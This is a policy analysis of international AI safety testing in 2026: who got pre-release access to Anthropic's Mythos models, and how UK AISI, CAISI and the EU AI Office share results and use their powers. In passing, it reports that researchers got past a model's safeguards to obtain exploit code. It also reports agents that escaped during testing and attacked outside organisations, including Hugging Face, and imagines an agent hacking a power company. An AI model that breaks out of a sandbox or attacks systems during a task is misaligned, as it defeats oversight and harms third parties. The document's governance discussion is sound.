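Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). That month Anthropic also announced that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would join Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two versions of a new model, Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, for the public. Quartz reported that UK AISI, the US government and other outside groups had helped to test both before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

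On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone. The EU lost its access within days of the offer.

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's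 account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely.

UK AISI's work on the model before launch did not spare British users from the directive. When Anthropic announced the return of access, the tests it cited were CAISI's. In the same post, it promised US government testers more early access to its models and safeguards, with Anthropic staff and computing power to help them, but made no such promise to foreign testers. The executive order of 2 June had also just envisaged a voluntary preview for the US government ahead of any other "trusted partner", as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out.

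Chatham House argued that keeping models from allies and foreign safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis caused by AI, and weakens the evidence that everyone would need during such a crisis. This seems right for pre-release testing, at least where the foreign tester is good. UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that CAISI had apparently missed, and American users benefit when developers fix them. The argument is weaker for the many organisations that would use a model without testing it, since each is another place where access could leak.

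### Britain loses access and gets it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. At about the same time, UK AISI tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, according to a government spokesperson cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

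The EU's access was improving slowly. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1. The talks had begun long before the AI Office's new powers came into force in August. Those powers may have helped, though none of the reports connects them to ENISA's access.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

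An unnamed American official explained the request to Politico by saying that the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before partners saw them. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Only weeks earlier, however, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the American review was quick enough to leave time for a British one, or the policy had exceptions.

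It is also uncertain whether the request caused the loss of access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats it as the cause. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports only that Anthropic appears to have followed the request. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, which leaves unclear who made that decision.

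Officials and commentators suggested other motives, all unconfirmed. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. TNW adds that, on this view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If Washington sees it that way, belonging to the Network might make access harder. No direct evidence supports this, and it doesn't explain the changes in British and EU access especially well, since both were members throughout.

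UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. He stressed that it could test those that were a jump for the whole industry. Focusing on those models is a sensible use of limited staff, but a tester usually learns whether a model is a jump by testing it. Until then, UK AISI would have to trust the developer's description.

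The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC reported that the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. There is better evidence from November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI and two private evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model underlying both before release.

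Britain had access in April, May and June, missed at least one model in September and had access again by November. Neither the 2024 agreement nor the rules of the International Network changed during those months, and UK AISI's skill as an evaluator presumably did not decline and then recover. Skill may explain why Anthropic went to UK AISI first in April, but it can't explain the interruption. The most likely cause is decisions made in Washington.

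Membership of the Network does not seem to have been necessary either. India is not one of the Network's ten members, but its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had received access to Mythos by November, according to The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. CERT-In was using the model only in small experiments to look for vulnerabilities, because it did not want to send sensitive data to servers it didn't control. This access differs from UK AISI's, because a defender that gets a model after launch can protect its own systems but cannot warn the developer about the model before other people start using it.

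### What the early tests were worth

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and found that it succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It also completed The Last Ones, a 32-step test, in three out of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. AISI noted that this was weak evidence about industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers. The testers also had not found the most the model could do, since its results were still improving when it reached their limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

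In May UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

The rise from three to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally able, chance would divide the nine successes in twenty attempts at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result and the general trend make real improvement more likely. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat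 the faster trend.

The length of task that models can handle grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. ENISA started testing a Mythos model about five months after UK AISI did. At the faster rate, models would have become able to handle tasks twice as long during that delay, and Anthropic had already released the next version by the time ENISA started.

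Narayan said in April that the institute had already acted on what it found. Its public advice was fairly ordinary. It told organisations to install security updates promptly, control access to their systems, configure them securely and keep thorough logs. It also pointed them to Cyber Essentials, a government scheme that helps organisations guard against common attacks. Because the advice was public, a bank in Belgium could read it on the same day as a bank in Britain.

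The published scores were also useful to other governments. At the time, some people thought Mythos was marketing hype and others thought it was a turning point in hacking. A test by someone other than Anthropic narrowed the range of opinion for everybody. A country without access can therefore benefit from a partner that has it, even without an agreement.

But other governments could not choose what was tested. If French officials wanted to know whether Mythos could break into a system that French hospitals use, they could not find out from UK AISI's scores or run the test themselves. They also had to take the British results largely on trust. Because UK AISI had access to the model, it could ask a follow-up question within days, discuss an odd result with Anthropic and find out which of its own tests had become too easy. A body that only reads published results cannot develop this part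 of its ability to judge models.

### Deciding what to pass on

A body with access must decide how much to tell partners who have none. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a way for the International Network to make that decision. Sharing helps members agree on risks, builds trust and avoids duplicate work. It can also anger developers, who may stop handing over models that no law obliges them to provide, and a leak may help criminals or rival states.

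Under Thurnherr's test, an institute that has information that would be useful to share asks whether it might contain sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information with the whole Network. If either is yes, it should keep the information from the Network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute has to decide according to its own priorities.

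| What to do | Information that Thurnherr puts here |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods; results on released models; pre-release results once the model is out |
| Hold back from the Network | Pre-release results before launch; access to the unreleased model; model weights and other trade secrets; reports of cyber incidents at developers |

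UK AISI's April result shows how the test works. Suppose that a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, UK AISI knew that the model had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The answer to the first question is yes, because the score would reveal that the model exists and how well it can hack, and Anthropic's competitors would like to know both. One yes is enough to keep a result from the Network, so UK AISI should not tell the Network, although it might tell CAISI if its contract with Anthropic allows.

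A week later, Anthropic had announced the model and described its hacking ability. Publishing the score would then reveal little private information, but Anthropic might still resent a result it had no chance to respond to, so the answer to the first question was unclear. The answer to the second was probably no, because a bare score contains no instructions for an attacker. UK AISI therefore had to use its judgement, and it chose to publish. That seems right, since defenders everywhere needed to know and the harm to Anthropic was small.

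The transcripts of the three successful attacks, however, record each command the model tried, and a criminal might learn from them how to guide a similar model through a real network. Thurnherr generally puts detailed methods in the middle group. But for a model this good at hacking, the answer to the second question looks much closer to yes, and UK AISI would have good reason to keep the transcripts to itself.

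This makes it hard for partners to check the work. The Network advises evaluators to keep complete logs so that others can find mistakes, but these logs are the riskiest for UK AISI to circulate. One way round this is for a French or Japanese tester to spend a few months at UK AISI, read the transcripts there and report home on whether the work was sound. Britain and the United States already envisaged staff exchanges in their 2024 agreement, and other members could do the same, provided that developers agreed.

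The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each body that receives a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it. If UK AISI tells one partner, the risk is 2%. If it tells all nine other members of the Network, the risk is 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17%. This is the main reason why a government might share information with a single ally but not with the whole Network. The calculation assumes that all partners are equally careful. A government that knows which ones are careless can reduce the risk by leaving them out.

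The Canadian AI Safety Institute argued for openness in the 2026 paper on disclosure that it contributed to the Network's discussions. The Network's own experience partly supports that position. For example, a reader could spot the swapped model labels in the third joint exercise only because the detailed results were available to compare. Thurnherr also warns against too little duplication, since a shared method that nobody else has tested may be wrong everywhere it is used. These are good arguments for publishing methods, failures and results on released models. They are weaker for an unreleased model with dangerous abilities, because the extra readers who might catch a mistake include people who want to use the model for an attack.

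Timing is the hardest part. Other governments would find a warning most useful before launch, when they could still tell hospitals and power companies to prepare, but Thurnherr would have UK AISI stay silent during that period. As a compromise, UK AISI might tell its partners that a model with much better hacking skills is likely to appear within weeks, without naming the developer or sharing the scores. Its partners would then have to act on its word alone, which is a lot to ask, and some would guess the developer anyway.

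One of Thurnherr's assumptions also looks weaker now. Thurnherr treated the British and American institutes as equally privileged because both have frontier developers in their own countries, though he warned that they might lose this advantage. In 2026 the US government treated UK AISI as a foreign body whose access could wait. If Britain's access depends on American goodwill, it has more reason to be careful about what it shares, since it could lose access to the next model if something leaked through the Network.

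### Could the Network bargain for access?

Supporters of the Network might reply that it failed to secure access in 2026 because nobody used it for that purpose. Its members could negotiate together and ask developers to let all of them test a model or none. Chatham House urges middle powers to cooperate more closely, though it does not suggest that their testers negotiate jointly. It also reports an attempt at the G7 to renegotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. That scheme would be a deal between governments.

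The EU has a large market and binding law, and UK AISI finds flaws that developers want to fix. All the members are customers, or have companies that are, and American politicians worry about losing them. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warned that companies and governments may turn to Chinese models if they think Washington could cut off American ones without notice. No member has all of these advantages, so the members could gain by combining them.

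The United States belongs to the Network and is unlikely to join a campaign against its own export policy, and the Network can't bind a member that disagrees. The other members could form a smaller group without it, but they would still have to negotiate with Washington as well as with the developers. In June the directive stopped Anthropic from giving the EU access it had already offered, so a better offer from European testers would have changed nothing. Verdier's point about regulators applies here, because evaluators have no authority to trade concessions on tariffs or intelligence for access to a model. Ministers do have that authority, and a minister reportedly got the September request withdrawn.

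Britain might also be a reluctant partner. Suppose that, acting alone, Britain would get early access to eight of the next ten frontier models and the EU to two. If they agreed to accept only models offered to both, and developers offered both of them five of the ten, the EU would gain three models and Britain would lose three. On these invented numbers, Britain should refuse unless the EU gives it something in return or it expects its access without the agreement to fall below five. Before September 2026 such a fall would have seemed far-fetched. It now looks like a risk worth insuring against, but not yet the most likely outcome.

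The group would be more likely to get access if it asked a developer to admit one or two evaluators instead of nine. Those evaluators would test on behalf of the rest and give them an agreed summary. The developer would deal with few outsiders, and the risk of a leak would stay low. Britain would lose nothing, since it would probably do much of the testing and could ask the others to pay for part of it. The others would get answers to some of their own questions, and visiting staff could make sure they understood the results well enough to disagree with them. Each government would still decide for itself what to do.

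Even this would fail whenever Washington objected, so a body outside the United States needs a way to work without early access, such as studying models with public weights. Kimi K3, one such model, completed The Last Ones only about three months after Mythos Preview did. A European evaluator without access to Mythos in April could have studied a weaker version of the same ability by the end of July, on its own computers and without anyone's permission. It would have learned nothing about Anthropic's safeguards, but its staff could have practised on a model capable of carrying out an attack.

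## The United States: taking part while deciding alone

CAISI needs partners less than any other national AI safety body. Most leading developers are American companies, so the US government can deal with them at home, whether it wants early access to their models or wants to keep foreigners from using them. Yet CAISI founded the International Network in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, and the United States remains a member.

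### What CAISI is for

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The testing changed less than his complaint suggests. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) has CAISI concentrate on demonstrable risks such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, and the old institute had already tested models for hacking and biology in 2024. CAISI also had to assess adversaries' models, including for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, which was a clearer change.

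CAISI's new duties abroad were to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, gave similar reasons for staying in the Network. According to its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

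Other members presumably pursue national interests too, and the United States is more open about it. But this behavior is closer to that of Verdier's regulators, who negotiate for their own countries, than to that of Slaughter's, who persuade one another on the merits. Partners have to ask whether an American proposal is good science, good for American companies, or both.

### How CAISI tests models

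CAISI's access depends on voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If nearly all of these came after the first agreements, CAISI completed about two a month.

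Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses nine requests in ten. A tester with the public version would see it complete about 6% of them. That is a fair estimate of what a casual user could do, but a thief who stole the weights and removed the safeguards could use the model to complete 60%. A government needs both figures, and it can't measure the larger one without the developer's help.

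The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from across the government, and evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's tests. Access to these people is a large part of why CAISI can manage without foreign partners. A small country's institute might have to go abroad for an expert on nerve agents or attacks on power grids, while CAISI can ask the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy.

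### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Chatham House noted that the government had reportedly considered asking for 90 days' access to new models before companies lobbied it down to 30.

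The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a process that starts with classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can then choose which trusted partners get the model next.

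The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", although many summaries, including PBS's, describe them as a period before public release. The difference matters to foreign testers. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October. The American government could have it from 1 September. UK AISI would get the model two weeks before the public if Washington and the developer accepted it as a trusted partner, and would get no early access otherwise.

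CAISI's role in this is small. The order doesn't name it, and the director of NIST is only one of several officials whom the agencies in charge must consult. CAISI represents the United States in the Network but doesn't control the most sensitive American testing, so its foreign counterparts can't get access to that testing through good relations with CAISI. The threshold also depends on hacking alone, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

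On the day of the order, the White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, which it called government overreach, according to King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*. Developers could still regard taking part as optional. Ten days later, the White House used export controls to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model now has to consider how the government might respond to a refusal.

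Officials finalised the voluntary scheme on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measures they would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The administration then turned to what Trump called self-policing. On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI, and CAISI has become the Center for Advancing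 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The older name is still clearer for a body whose work goes back to 2023.

By November, CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer reported a smaller gap, almost sixfold.

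### From an American draft to common guidance

CAISI has had more influence on the Network's written guidance than one would expect from its budget. In December 2025 it hosted the members in San Diego to discuss good practice in automated tests. On 30 January 2026 NIST released CAISI's draft on the same subject, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March. The Network published its list of agreed points two weeks after the draft, and NIST said these reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. The Network published its full guidance in July.

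NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* outlines the draft, and the International Network's July document credits specific parts of it, so readers can see what the members kept and changed.

| Subject | NIST AI 800-2 | The Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Three parts: setting objectives and choosing tests; running them; analysing and reporting results | Main sections match the first two parts; interpreting results is out of scope |
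| Designing a test | Guided the Network's three principles | Comparability, external validity and cost control |
| Bringing out a model's ability | "Performance optimisation" | "Capability elicitation", with UK AISI's three-way split of the questions |
| Agents | Included | Left out; readers go to NIST AI 800-2 and other works |

The American influence is clearest in the design principles, which CAISI had already put in writing. External validity means a test should resemble real use, so an evaluator testing a customer-service chatbot should write the sort of messages customers send. Cost control means choosing the number of questions and attempts to suit the budget. A Korean company that hires an evaluator who follows the guidance will get a test designed on these principles.

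The British had more influence on the guidance about elicitation. The Network chose "elicitation", the word safety testers use for finding abilities that a model doesn't show by default, over "performance optimisation", which sounds like an effort to get the best out of a product. It also took its practical advice on dividing up the questions from UK AISI. The guidance cites Singapore's guide to testing applications several times and mentions the EU's requirements for valid and reproducible tests in a footnote. But it refers to NIST AI 800-2 about ten times, more than to any other work.

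The San Diego meeting came before the draft, though, so CAISI may have got some of its ideas from the other members. Without the Americans, the Network would probably have built on British and Singaporean work and given similar advice in different words. As in the protocol game from the first section, most of the gain comes from agreeing at all, and CAISI's influence adds much less.

Still, CAISI won it with little effort. It brought a written text when the others needed a starting point, even though the United States was missing from the published list of participants in the third joint exercise. The series of follow-up papers has contributions from Canada, the EU, France and Singapore but none from the United States, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*.

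The other members also became slightly dependent on NIST. Their guidance refers readers to an initial American draft for further detail, and NIST can revise that draft without asking them. If a later version dropped a practice they cared about, they would have to write that part themselves.

### The case for acting alone

An American official who wanted to leave the Network could first argue that CAISI works faster alone. CAISI can begin work on the day a developer hands over a model, and if it finds something alarming, the officials who can act on it are in the same government. The Network published a summary of its third exercise in July 2025 but did not publish the full account until January 2026. Anthropic could now release three new models in that time.

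Secrecy is an even better reason. A classified hacking test might use techniques that American spies still rely on, or reveal which American systems are weak. Every partner who saw it would add to the risk of a leak.

Foreign partners also give the United States no new authority over American developers, because the US government can already give a developer orders, as it did in June, while foreign testers can only advise. A network that works by agreement tends to start with easier subjects, as its first guidance did, so CAISI's few experts could spend months helping weaker institutes write down what CAISI already knows.

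Before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, he wrote of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that he then ruled out sharing advances or integrating with China because the United States was so far ahead. That position leaves no room for global control of AI, because an international authority could only take something away from a country that thinks it will stay ahead.

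These are good arguments for keeping the final decision and a closed stage of testing under American control. They are much weaker arguments for leaving the Network, which doesn't ask members to share unreleased models, reveal classified tests or accept a joint verdict. The United States can run secret tests and remain a member, as it does now.

The argument about weak partners also doesn't apply to UK AISI, which is larger than CAISI and has a better record of finding vulnerabilities. Acting alone is fast only if the tester has enough staff, and CAISI may not have enough on $10 million a year.

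### What it costs

A purely American programme would miss some harms that appear abroad. In the Network's third exercise, two agents refused to help with a mobile-money scam in English but complied in Telugu. A classified test of hacking ability would not reveal this. The failure also matters in the United States, because some Americans speak Telugu and use the same models.

For now, the United States can read such results without doing the work, because the other members publish them. It benefits from this arrangement as long as they keep paying for the tests and happen to study the questions that matter to CAISI.

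Lost trust is a larger drawback. Suppose a South American government thinks a Chinese model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. It believes a neutral tester would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a warning from that tester would raise its estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 90%. If it believes that CAISI, whose government competes with China, would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, the same warning from CAISI would raise the estimate only to 60%.

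If both testers issue a warning and their errors are independent, the estimate rises to 93%. With these invented numbers, a neutral partner's backing adds far more credibility to an American warning than American backing adds to the partner's. This is one reason for CAISI to publish jointly with UK AISI, as it did on Kimi K3, even when it could run all the tests itself.

Publishing the methods would also help, because nobody would then have to guess at CAISI's motives. Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, argued for this in August in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, writing that powerful systems need consistent checks against public benchmarks that people can interpret (Taylor, 2026). Instead, the government has kept its testing scheme hidden, and CAISI has released no new research.

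In November New York launched its own programme to test AI models, with more than 80 scientists, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could not simply take companies at their word. The programme can study only what companies make public, so it can't replace CAISI's access to unreleased models. But New York would have had less reason to build it if CAISI were publishing what it learns from those models.

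Secrecy also hinders the goal of dominating international standards, since nobody can adopt a standard they aren't allowed to read. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. It is unclear how much these partnerships involve testing. If China does offer those countries a published testing method and help in using it, the Network's guidance could compete with it, but the classified American method could not. This is probably the best reason for the United States to stay a member.

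### A direct line to Beijing

The United States also cooperates outside any network when it sees a reason to. China confirmed in May 2026 that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised limiting the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practice on subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons, with no bargaining over export controls or access to American models.

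On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed a notification system to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, the weekend before. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments planned to hold the next exchange no later than November.

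Such a channel could be valuable without shared tests. If an American company's AI agent escaped during an evaluation and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack. A call from Washington saying that it was an accident and that the company was shutting the agent down could prevent retaliation. The two governments would not have to agree on how to measure a model's abilities or give each other access to their developers.

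But Beijing would have to believe the call, and a government that really had attacked would say the same thing. The agent's logs would be better evidence, but they would also show a rival what the model can do, which Trump has refused to share. The two governments would need to agree in advance on the minimum evidence to include with a warning.

They haven't yet explained what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agencies will use it, according to VietNamNet. If every unintended action by an agent counts, officials will soon stop reading the messages, but if only deaths or blackouts count, most warnings will come too late. The Network could help, since Thurnherr thought institutes could safely share a definition of an AI incident. American officials could then bring Beijing a definition that ten members had already tried out.

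Washington also has to learn of an incident before it can warn anyone. In October, CAISI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency issued ten practices for developers whose agents get out of control during training or testing, one of which is to notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are voluntary, so if the company in the example didn't report the incident, Washington might first hear about it from Beijing.

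## The European Union: binding law and international standards

In the European Union, the developer of an advanced AI model must by law report a serious incident, and the EU AI Office can demand an explanation, whereas an American developer whose AI agent gets out of control can choose whether to tell the US government. The EU therefore has less need than most members of the International Network to bargain for information. But its law also relies on technical standards that private committees write, some of them outside Europe, and the EU has much less control over these standards.

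### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act puts its duties on providers, the companies that develop a general-purpose model and offer it in the EU. Every provider must document its model, tell businesses that build on it what the model can and can't do, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. Releasing the weights doesn't exempt a provider from these extra duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

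The threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). New models had to comply from 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. For the first year the Office could not enforce the rules and relied on talks with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still calls such talks the first tool of choice. Four formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

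| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demanding documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 companies in August; further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Testing a model, with access that the provider must supply | None reported |
| Measures (Article 93) | Requiring a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None reported |
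| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None reported |

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, allows the Office to evaluate a model only after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and only for one of two reasons. Either the information the Office has gathered is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

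Once it has a reason, the European Commission can demand more than a provider is likely to offer voluntarily. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists model weights, source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity, which keeps the provider from learning the questions in a private test.

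The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, but it must take into account any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible guard against bias, but it may leave few suitable candidates, because many evaluators gained their experience by working with developers.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission turn a provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk into binding commitments. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

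The 3% limit on fines exceeds €15 million for any company with turnover above €500 million, and reaches €300 million for a company with turnover of €10 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to the European Commission's edition of *Article 101*.

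Common test methods would help the Office if a developer argued in court that an evaluation was unsound. The Office could defend the evaluation more easily if evaluators from ten governments recommended the same method. UK AISI has less need for this support because it doesn't impose penalties that a developer could challenge.

### The first requests and the limits of the law

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Article 101 allows fines for providers of general-purpose models that don't comply with a request for information under Article 91, although the requests had the optional-sounding title "Simple request for information".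 By contrast, a company can leave a simple request about an AI system unanswered, according to Mondaq.

The October requests concerned incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked whether the incidents had affected anyone in the EU. It was still assessing the companies' replies when Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that it planned to open formal proceedings against both in December or January.

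The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. Legal experts doubted in October that it could reach incidents during testing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules apply to a model in testing only if it escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

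A court may eventually have to decide, and its answer would matter beyond these two companies. Developers can fix a dangerous model most easily before they release it. Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Office should at least learn that a model exists. But if the Act doesn't cover a model in testing, the Office may have no more right to test it before release than UK AISI does. It would then depend on the developer's goodwill, as it did while it waited for Mythos.

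Politics may also limit these powers. Bloomberg noted that the investigations could increase tension with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Officials deciding whether to withdraw an American model will know that Washington could retaliate, though the Act doesn't tell the Commission to consider that risk.

The Office also needs staff who can use its powers. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It has since made Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, its lead scientific adviser, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according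 to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

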